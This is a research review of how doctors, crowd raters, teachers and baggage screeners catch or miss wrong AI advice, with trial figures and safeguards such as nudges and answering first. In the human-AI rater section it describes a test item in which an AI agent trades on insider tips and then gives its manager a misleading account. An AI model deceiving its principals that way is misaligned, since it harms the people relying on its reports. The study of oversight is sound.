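For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. *Trust or Verify* (2025), the plan registered beforehand, assigned points to each part, so a physician who chose the wrong diagnosis could still get credit for sound reasoning. The markers didn't know which group a physician was in.

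| | Error-free advice | Mistakes in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for chosen diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three contained mistakes. If the two groups scored equally well on the other three, the physicians with wrong advice scored about 62% on the flawed ones, 23 points below the control group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

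The 23-point difference reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the lack of correct advice, which the control group had on the same three vignettes. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier trial in which physicians without a language model had a median score of 74% on complex vignettes. If the Pakistani physicians would also have scored 74% on their own, about 11 of the 23 points came from missing good advice and 12 from following bad advice. The doctors and cases were different, so this split is only illustrative. A third group with no advice would have shown the actual split.

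The trial also can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have scored the same 62% on the flawed vignettes, or lower. The trial does show that a hospital can't assume that reviewers who have taken a course won't be misled by wrong advice.

### How much experience protects

Before language models became common, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experienced doctors resist wrong advice better than beginners. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

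| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. As in the Lahore trial, the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so part of each group's drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of correct advice rather than from being misled.

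Experience seems to have protected doctors better in a dermatology study in *Nature Medicine* with nearly 800 participants. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when the AI gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while novices can treat it as part of the evidence.

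Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Warning doctors only about AI may therefore miss part of the problem, which is how they use any advice when they are unsure.

AI can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that reviewers may look less carefully where the AI has flagged nothing.

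### Which explanations help radiologists

Showing doctors the model's reasoning might help them recognize wrong advice, although earlier experiments with other readers found that explanations often persuade people without helping them spot errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of the explanation affects doctors' accuracy. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers relied on GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planting errors.

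| Output | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | Wrong first answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

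The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, partly because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when asked to reason step by step. The radiologists also followed right advice slightly more often with the reasoning (91–94%) than without it (81–90%). They followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw almost none (last column). For wrong advice, this doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning improved results by helping radiologists judge the advice.

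Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the advice's format from the effect of its quality. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

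The clearer result is that the list of five did harm. Radiologists with the list followed a wrong first answer at least twice as often as the other radiologists, even though doctors routinely draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. However, GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, so different cases might have given different figures.

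### Warning colours

A nudge is a change in how people see a choice that leaves them free to choose as before. The Lahore researchers designed their second trial to test one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, its registry entry, sets out a plan for 50 physicians with at least ten hours of training. All of them diagnose six vignettes with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contain deliberate mistakes. Half the physicians also see the nudge, which has two parts:

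1. A line at the top of the panel shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it can be wrong.
2. A colour next to each recommendation shows how confident three language models are in it, on average. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

Red means the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange means the average is above that accuracy but below 100%, and green means all three models are 100% confident. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 90% of the time and the models report confidence of 95%, 85% and 80%, the average is 87% and the physician sees red.

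This design tests a safeguard better than the first trial's, because both groups see the same wrong advice and differ only in the nudge. It can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the accuracy figure. The registry entry contains no results, so it can't show whether the nudge works.

Any benefit would also need to be reported separately for right and wrong advice. The main outcome is an average over all six vignettes, and half of the recommendations are wrong, so a nudge that only made physicians more suspicious would do well. If it raised the catch rate by 20 points and the false override rate by 5 points, physicians in the trial would catch 10 more mistakes per 100 recommendations and wrongly reject two or three more correct ones. If only 4% of recommendations were wrong, as might be the case in a hospital, they would catch about one more mistake per 100 and wrongly reject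 about five more correct recommendations.

The colours may also work better in the trial than in practice. A mistake that a researcher inserts probably contradicts what the three models would have recommended, so they have a good chance of flagging it. Real mistakes come from a language model, and other models may make the same ones. The physician sees green if all three models would give the same wrong diagnosis.

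### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing means making people think a decision through instead of going with their first impression. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose. When people work with AI, a common form is to require reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist who has already rated a mammogram as harmless can compare the AI's suggestion with that rating. Seeing the suggestion first may lead the radiologist to look for signs that confirm it.

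The best-known evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which found that forcing people to think reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than showing them simple explanations did. But people who enjoy mental effort benefited disproportionately, and people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make their work worse. Tired reviewers who are forced to answer every question twice may start entering anything for the first answer.

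The dermatology study also supports answering first. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, especially when the recommendation came with a fluent explanation.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice can lower clinicians' scores when the advice is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 that scored almost 90% on the trial's cases by itself. Clinicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The three-point gap could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but clinicians who saw the analysis first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors, so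 the trial can't show which order is safer when the model is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that a clinician's answer can influence the model's. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given the clinician's answer first, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore record the doctor's first answer without showing it to the model.

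### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

In those studies, whether the AI was right varied from case to case. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when an AI gradually fails. The simulated AI was not a language model but a classifier that labelled heart sound recordings "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers set its recommendations, so they controlled how often it was wrong.

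The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Each participant then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, using headphones and two visual displays of the sound. The AI was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the visual displays also came from different recordings than the sound, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

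Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every recommendation was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, participants who rejected a wrong recommendation gave the right answer. They therefore caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

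The participants could have done better by ignoring the AI. In the group that answered before seeing its recommendation, the accuracy of first answers didn't fall significantly over the four blocks. In the last three blocks, it was higher than the participants' accuracy with the AI, because they were changing right answers to wrong ones.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice didn't help in the last block. Participants who had to do this ended with 52% of their answers right (about 125 of 240), compared with 65% (about 155 of 240) for those who saw the advice first.

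Few participants realised that the AI had got worse. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants were about neutral towards it in a block where it was always wrong.

### Why answering first may have failed

The difference between the groups may be partly chance. The 95% interval for the 12.5-point gap in the last block, estimated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −2 to 27 points. The order of the AI's advice had a statistically significant effect on how accuracy changed from block to block, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. The evidence that answering first gave no overall protection is therefore firmer than the evidence that it does harm.

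That still needs explaining, given the earlier evidence. One reason may be the 96% figure. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of recordings alone and believes that the AI is right on 96%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they expect two kinds of disagreement:

- The AI is right and the doctor is wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of recordings.
- The doctor is right and the AI is wrong: 0.75 × 0.04 = 3% of recordings.

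The doctor would therefore expect the AI to be right in 24 out of 27 disagreements, or 89%. Deferring to the AI each time would be sensible if the 96% figure were true. Answering first makes the disagreement obvious but gives the doctor no reason to think the AI is the one that is wrong.

The number of disagreements could have given it away. With the same doctor, the AI's decline would look like this:

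| Block | AI right | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3 |
| 2 | 60% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 0% | 7.5 |

The fall from 90% to 60% adds only one or two disagreements, which a doctor could easily explain by harder recordings. By the last block, there is strong evidence that the AI has become less accurate. If it were still 96% accurate, fewer than one in a hundred blocks of ten would have seven or more disagreements. But to notice this, the doctor would have to count the disagreements and attribute them to the AI.

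Schlicker and colleagues found signs that the participants blamed themselves. In the group that answered first, confidence before seeing the recommendation fell over the four blocks, even though accuracy didn't. These participants repeatedly saw the recommendation contradict an answer they had already given. Those who saw the recommendation first gave only one answer and may have felt less contradicted. This could explain why the group that answered first did worse in the last block, though the researchers call their interpretation tentative. Fatigue from answering twice is a less likely explanation, because it should have lowered the accuracy of the first answers too.

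The task may also have given participants too little evidence for checking the AI's advice. A participant who disagreed with the AI could replay the recording but couldn't examine the patient, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. A first answer should help more when the reviewer can settle a disagreement with other evidence, such as a date in a court file. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with feedback after each recording.

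In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, doctors also struggled to learn from evidence against an AI. The AI sorted patients by how sensitive they supposedly were to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment did nothing, so patients recovered equally often with and without it. DHInsights reports that the doctors didn't notice this and seemed no better at identifying the AI's errors than laypeople in an earlier study.

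A hospital is better placed than one doctor to notice such a decline, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for monitoring. If doctors recorded their answers before seeing the AI's, they could track how often the two disagreed. In the example above, 24 doctors who each classified ten recordings would disagree with the AI about 72 times when it was 90% accurate and 108 times when it was 60% accurate. Answering first could therefore help the hospital even if it doesn't improve the doctors' decisions. Sánchez also proposes disagreement rates as a safety measure, but notes that nobody has yet shown that they work.

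### From vignettes to routine work

Experience is the best supported of these protections, though it made no difference in the heart-sound study. Training and nudges remain unproven, because training was not tested against an untrained group and nudges have no reported results. On explanations, the radiology trial gives hospitals a reason to avoid long lists of diagnoses, but no reason to expect written reasoning to expose a wrong diagnosis. Having doctors answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced deference in some experiments but did not in the one where the AI broke down, so relying on it alone would be risky for a hospital.

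Almost all of this evidence comes from vignettes or isolated recordings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, order a test or see the patient again next week, so some wrong advice that misled doctors in these trials would not mislead them in practice. On the other hand, the doctors in these trials had no other patients waiting, and some knew that researchers were studying how they used AI.

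The error rates were also artificial. In the Lahore trials, half of the recommendations were wrong, and in the mammography study, 30% of those after the first ten were wrong. As with Biro's drafts, doctors may be less careful in routine work, where errors are rarer. But they could also catch a larger share of those errors, because the Lahore researchers deliberately made theirs subtle. The trials are more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting how many errors a particular hospital will catch.

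A 75-minute session also can't show how years of AI use affect a reviewer's skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, doctors who answer before seeing the AI's answer will gradually have worse answers to compare with it.

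## 416 raters checking AI answers, with and without AI help

The first Lahore trial had no comparison group without AI advice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people judge the same 3,957 items with and without AI help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people in July and August 2026. Each item received nine judgements, three from people working alone and three from people using each of two forms of AI help.

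The items come from eight collections of test questions with gold answers:

| What the rater decides | Items |
|---|---|
| Which of four answers to a question about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Which of two AI replies a user preferred | 800 |
| Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse | 640 |
| Whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive | 464 |
| The answer to a reasoning puzzle | 300 |
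| The answer to a factual question that calls for a web search | 300 |
| The answer to a question about bias and fairness, based on laws and medical sources | 120 |
| Whether an AI agent's trace shows suspicious behaviour | 106 |

Shi and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They also gave the items to two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Raters working alone saw neither model's answer. The human answer to each item is the one with the most votes from three raters.

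### Opportunity, risk and the best possible score

The unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they were often right on different ones:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity is the share of items that the raters get right and the model gets wrong, here 12.7%. The risk is the reverse, here 15.5%. Choosing between the two answers on each item could score at most 78.0%, which is the 65.3% that Sonnet got right plus the 12.7% that only the raters got right, because both were wrong on the remaining 22%.

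Replacing Sonnet's answers with the raters' would have corrected 12.7% of the items and introduced errors in 15.5%, lowering accuracy by 2.8 points. In an approval review, the raters would have caught 37% of Sonnet's wrong answers (the catch rate) and overridden 24% of its correct ones (the false override rate).

People and Sonnet tended to find the same items hard. Both were wrong on more than the 13% of items (0.375 × 0.347) expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. The mistakes of the two models, Sonnet and Gemini, overlapped even more. On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, choosing the correct answer whenever either model gave it would have scored 74.9%. Doing the same with people and either model would have scored at least 78.1%. An organisation looking for a second opinion might therefore gain more from people than from another model, even if the other model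 is more accurate.

### A list of answers or a task split into parts

In one form of help, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers to each item, with a short reason for each, and the rater chose one. Shi and colleagues shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in each, so that raters wouldn't just pick the one with the highest confidence.

Gemini provided the other. It divided each item into smaller questions and answered each question several times. When its answers to a question mostly agreed, it filled in that answer, which the rater could edit. The rater answered the remaining questions. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

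The idea was to save raters' effort for the parts where Gemini was unsure, but there were few of these. On the cultural items, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

### How the average hides the damage

Overall accuracy barely moved. It went from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the split task. The picture changes when the items are separated by whether the model, working alone, got them right:

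| | All items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| List from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |

| | All items | Gemini right | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Split task from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 653 right and 347 wrong. With the list, raters would give about 48 more right answers on the items Sonnet got right and about 56 fewer on the items it got wrong. The net loss is only about eight right answers, but raters would correct 71 of Sonnet's mistakes instead of 127. The best possible score from combining their answers with Sonnet's therefore drops from 78.0% to about 72.4%. For the split task and Gemini, the best possible combined score drops from 76.6% to about 71.4%, even though the raters became more accurate overall.

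An organisation that already uses the model's answers benefits from review only when a reviewer corrects a wrong one, and raters with AI help made about two-fifths fewer of these corrections than unaided raters. For example, when detailed plans for a household robot were unsafe, unaided raters judged them correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters with the list and 84.9% for those with the split task.

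The effects also varied greatly by subject. Both forms of help raised accuracy on the fairness items by more than 30 points. On the factual questions, the list lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, possibly because the advice was poor. Sonnet could search the web when it answered those questions on its own but not when it wrote the lists.

A list can mislead raters, as one deception item shows. In it, an AI agent trades shares after repeated insider tips and tells its manager that it had considered the tips. The gold answer is "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. The list gave a reason for each answer, and all three raters who saw the list chose "deceptive", with less confidence than the unaided raters reported. The gold answer is debatable because the agent also denied acting directly on the tips. Shi and colleagues accepted collections in which up to 10% of gold answers might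 be wrong, so some apparent corrections may be mistakes.

When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but a lower-ranked one was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on the items about preferred replies.

Splitting a task can mislead people in a different way. One question was which Danish film director was born exactly 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but raters saw only its answers to the parts. Each started from a different pre-filled fact, such as "Ole Palsbo, born 1909", and ended up with a different wrong director.

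### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. On the household robot items, only 11 people gave all 1,920 unaided judgements, so a few unusually careful people could account for part of the difference. The list and split-task comparisons also use the same unaided raters, so neither independently confirms the other.

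The raters with AI help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following its advice. A difference in ability between the groups would not explain this well, because a more able group should do better on both kinds of item.

A small data-handling error accounted for most of the split task's apparent advantage on the cultural items until the researchers fixed it. These items required four true-or-false answers in a set format, and the researchers' program initially discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings because people had typed something like "1. TRUE". It discarded only 0.08% of the split-task ratings, where the form controlled what people typed.

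An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less harm from showing raters a list of answers. Raters saw GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers on items where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The list therefore didn't clearly help raters correct the model's mistakes, but it didn't reduce their corrections either.

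Professionals might resist wrong AI advice better than Prolific workers do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the two groups on decisions about tutoring. When they saw a wrong AI label, Prolific workers were wrong 75.5% of the time and tutors 66.0%. The gap disappeared when the AI gave only its reasoning.

### Why confidence didn't reveal whom to trust

To use the opportunity, a system has to choose between the human's answer and the model's for each item. Shi and colleagues tried basing that choice on confidence. One rule took the human's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and another took whichever answer was given with more confidence. They measured the model's confidence by asking the model for it, or by asking the same question five times and checking how well the answers agreed.

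On the test items, Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and the best rule for combining it with unaided raters scored 68.0%. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would have scored 79.1%. Across 260 combinations of item collection, confidence measure and source of answers, the rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model. Even this average overstates how well the rules worked, because the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

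Sonnet's stated confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is right. Between a right answer and a wrong one, its confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a rule for sending items to people has to find those where the model is wrong and people are right, and low confidence often marks an item that is hard for everyone. One rule sent people 83 more of Sonnet's items than a simple comparison of confidence did, and it corrected 17 answers but made 16 correct ones wrong.

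Confident mistakes are another obstacle. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks, people unanimously gave the right answer and Sonnet gave the wrong one all five times. Their confidence scores tied, so the rule that compared them kept Sonnet's answer. Rescaling confidence so that "80% sure" means right 80% of the time doesn't solve this, because the model's confident mistakes still rank alongside its confident right answers.

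Features of the answer itself may sometimes be better clues. In most of the cultural items, only one of the four answers is true, but Sonnet sometimes marked several as true. When people and Sonnet disagreed in these cases, only people were right 96 times and only Sonnet was right 23 times. Taking the human answer in those disagreements would have raised accuracy on the cultural items by about six points. But the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the gold answers, and it depends on a quirk of one collection.

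Choosing by confidence worked better in an earlier study of fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and people on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using the human answers for those 280 gained about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off that did best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

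In the study by Xu and colleagues, unaided raters were right 28.4% of the time on a test set of low-confidence items, compared with 37.7% for GPT-5-mini, so sending all of those items to people would have made the results worse. Across all the test items, using confidence to choose between the model's answers and the raters' raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. An organisation can check whether people would do better than its own model by having them answer a few hundred of the model's least confident items and scoring both against gold answers.

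### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested nine forms of help, using the AI's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence in different combinations. On the 280 doubtful sentences, only search results with selected quotes significantly improved the raters' accuracy overall. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference.

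Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Unlike a wrong verdict, quotes are probably still useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. With the quotes, majority votes reached 84.5% on the doubtful sentences, and people and AI combined reached 91.3% on the full set.

Showing quotes and a verdict together can still help overall, as it did with the court assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested.

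Quotes also stopped helping as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotes no longer improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than working alone. An organisation that tests its review screen on new staff may need to test it again a few months later.

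### When reviewers spoil correct answers

The 15.5% risk in the study by Shi and colleagues matters more in ordinary use than it did in the study. The researchers chose collections on which a model scored below 70% and rejected some on which it scored about 96%. If a model were wrong only 4% of the time, and people replaced its answers with the same catch rate (37%) and false override rate (24%), they would correct about 1.5% of its answers (the opportunity) and spoil about 23% (the risk). People would probably do better on easier items, and reviewers who see the model's answer will replace it less often. Even so, the risk can exceed the model's error rate, which is the upper limit on the opportunity.

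Caution can catch errors, but it can also spoil correct answers. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people correctly accepted. Refusing 15 safe tasks to catch 48 unsafe ones may be reasonable for a robot that could start a fire, but probably not for a program that answers questions about opening hours.

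People may also find errors because they expect to. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, participants judged whether an AI's plan and draft contained errors. They were right more often on tasks that contained errors than on tasks that didn't. A reviewer whose queue contains many planted errors may similarly start to doubt good work.

Professionals can also give an AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, partly because they underweighted them. The AI was an older kind of program, not a language model. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI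 help. Dividing the cases this way again requires knowing whether to trust the person or the AI.

### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Reviewers can also change a wrong output without fully correcting it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect. They also showed a grade of 5 out of 10, which they attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. This grade was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the student deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct and the student deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grades.

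| | Average error left, colleague's grade | Average error left, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that teachers left a 22% larger error when they thought a harsh grade came from an AI rather than a colleague. The 22% is the difference of 0.30 points, adjusted for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics, divided by the error left with a colleague's grade. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%, and the interval for the adjusted figure runs from roughly 8% to 36%. The label probably mattered, but 22% is an imprecise estimate of its effect.

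The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* overstates the result, because the label made no significant difference to lenient grades. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the AI's harsh grades because they considered it competent. But in the same paper, teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, which makes this explanation hard to accept.

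The experiment shows that teachers can correct a wrong grade only partly. They only had to count the correct answers, but those who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade were still off by 1.4 points on average, nearly half the original error. If a school treated every changed grade as a correction, it would include a change from 5 to 6 that left the student two points short. The experiment can't show how often teachers would change a correct grade to a wrong one, because every grade they reviewed was wrong.

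## Airport baggage screening: testing reviewers with planted threats

Someone who reviews a good language model's outputs may read a hundred correct ones before reaching an error, whereas the Greek teachers saw only wrong grades. Airport baggage screeners have a similar job, because nearly every bag is harmless and they seldom learn about a weapon they missed. Many airports therefore plant pictures of weapons in the screeners' queue. Organisations can plant errors among a model's outputs for the same reasons.

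### Threat image projection

The aviation industry calls this method threat image projection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to introduce it, in the hope of making screeners more diligent. It works like this:

1. Software takes a stored X-ray picture of a threat, such as a gun, and adds it to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The bag itself doesn't change.
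2. The screener examines the image and either raises an alarm or lets the bag through.
3. A message immediately tells the screener that the gun was a test, and whether they caught or missed it.
4. If the screener raises an alarm when the software has inserted nothing, the message makes that clear too, because the bag may contain a real threat.
5. The software records each response.

These records let the airport calculate a catch rate without searching bags that screeners have already passed. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

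### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Untrained volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

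Part of the explanation is a change in how much evidence people want before they answer "yes". Suppose a certain dark shape is 20 times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in a harmless bag. If a share *p* of all bags contain weapons, the odds that this bag contains one are

20 × *p* / (1 − *p*)

When half of all bags contain weapons, the odds that this bag contains one are 20 to 1, a 95% chance. When one bag in a hundred does, the odds are 20 to 99, a 17% chance. A screener trying only to be right as often as possible would stop the bag in the first case and pass it in the second, although the picture is identical. This would be a terrible policy at an airport, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag.

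In terms of signal detection theory, this person has raised their threshold for answering "yes". A higher threshold should produce more misses but fewer false alarms, whereas carelessness alone would not be expected to reduce false alarms. Wolfe's own account of the research, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports more misses and fewer false alarms, and the reverse when targets are very common.

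The threshold is only part of the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets are rare, people also answer "no" faster and look at fewer of the objects in each picture. Similarly, a reviewer of AI-drafted letters could notice an odd date and assume it is probably fine, or stop reading before reaching it.

Reviewers also seem more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of it, a reviewer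 who regularly catches wrong dates could still be poor at catching a kind of error that turns up once a year.

Most reviewers never learn whether they were right, and it is less clear how much rarity affects people in that position. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports experiments in which people missed targets more often when targets were rare if they received feedback after each picture, but not reliably without feedback.

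### What bursts of frequent targets changed

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that one, people saw a short burst of pictures in which targets were common, and they received feedback on every answer. They then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary pictures, which came without feedback. They also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the burst had lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

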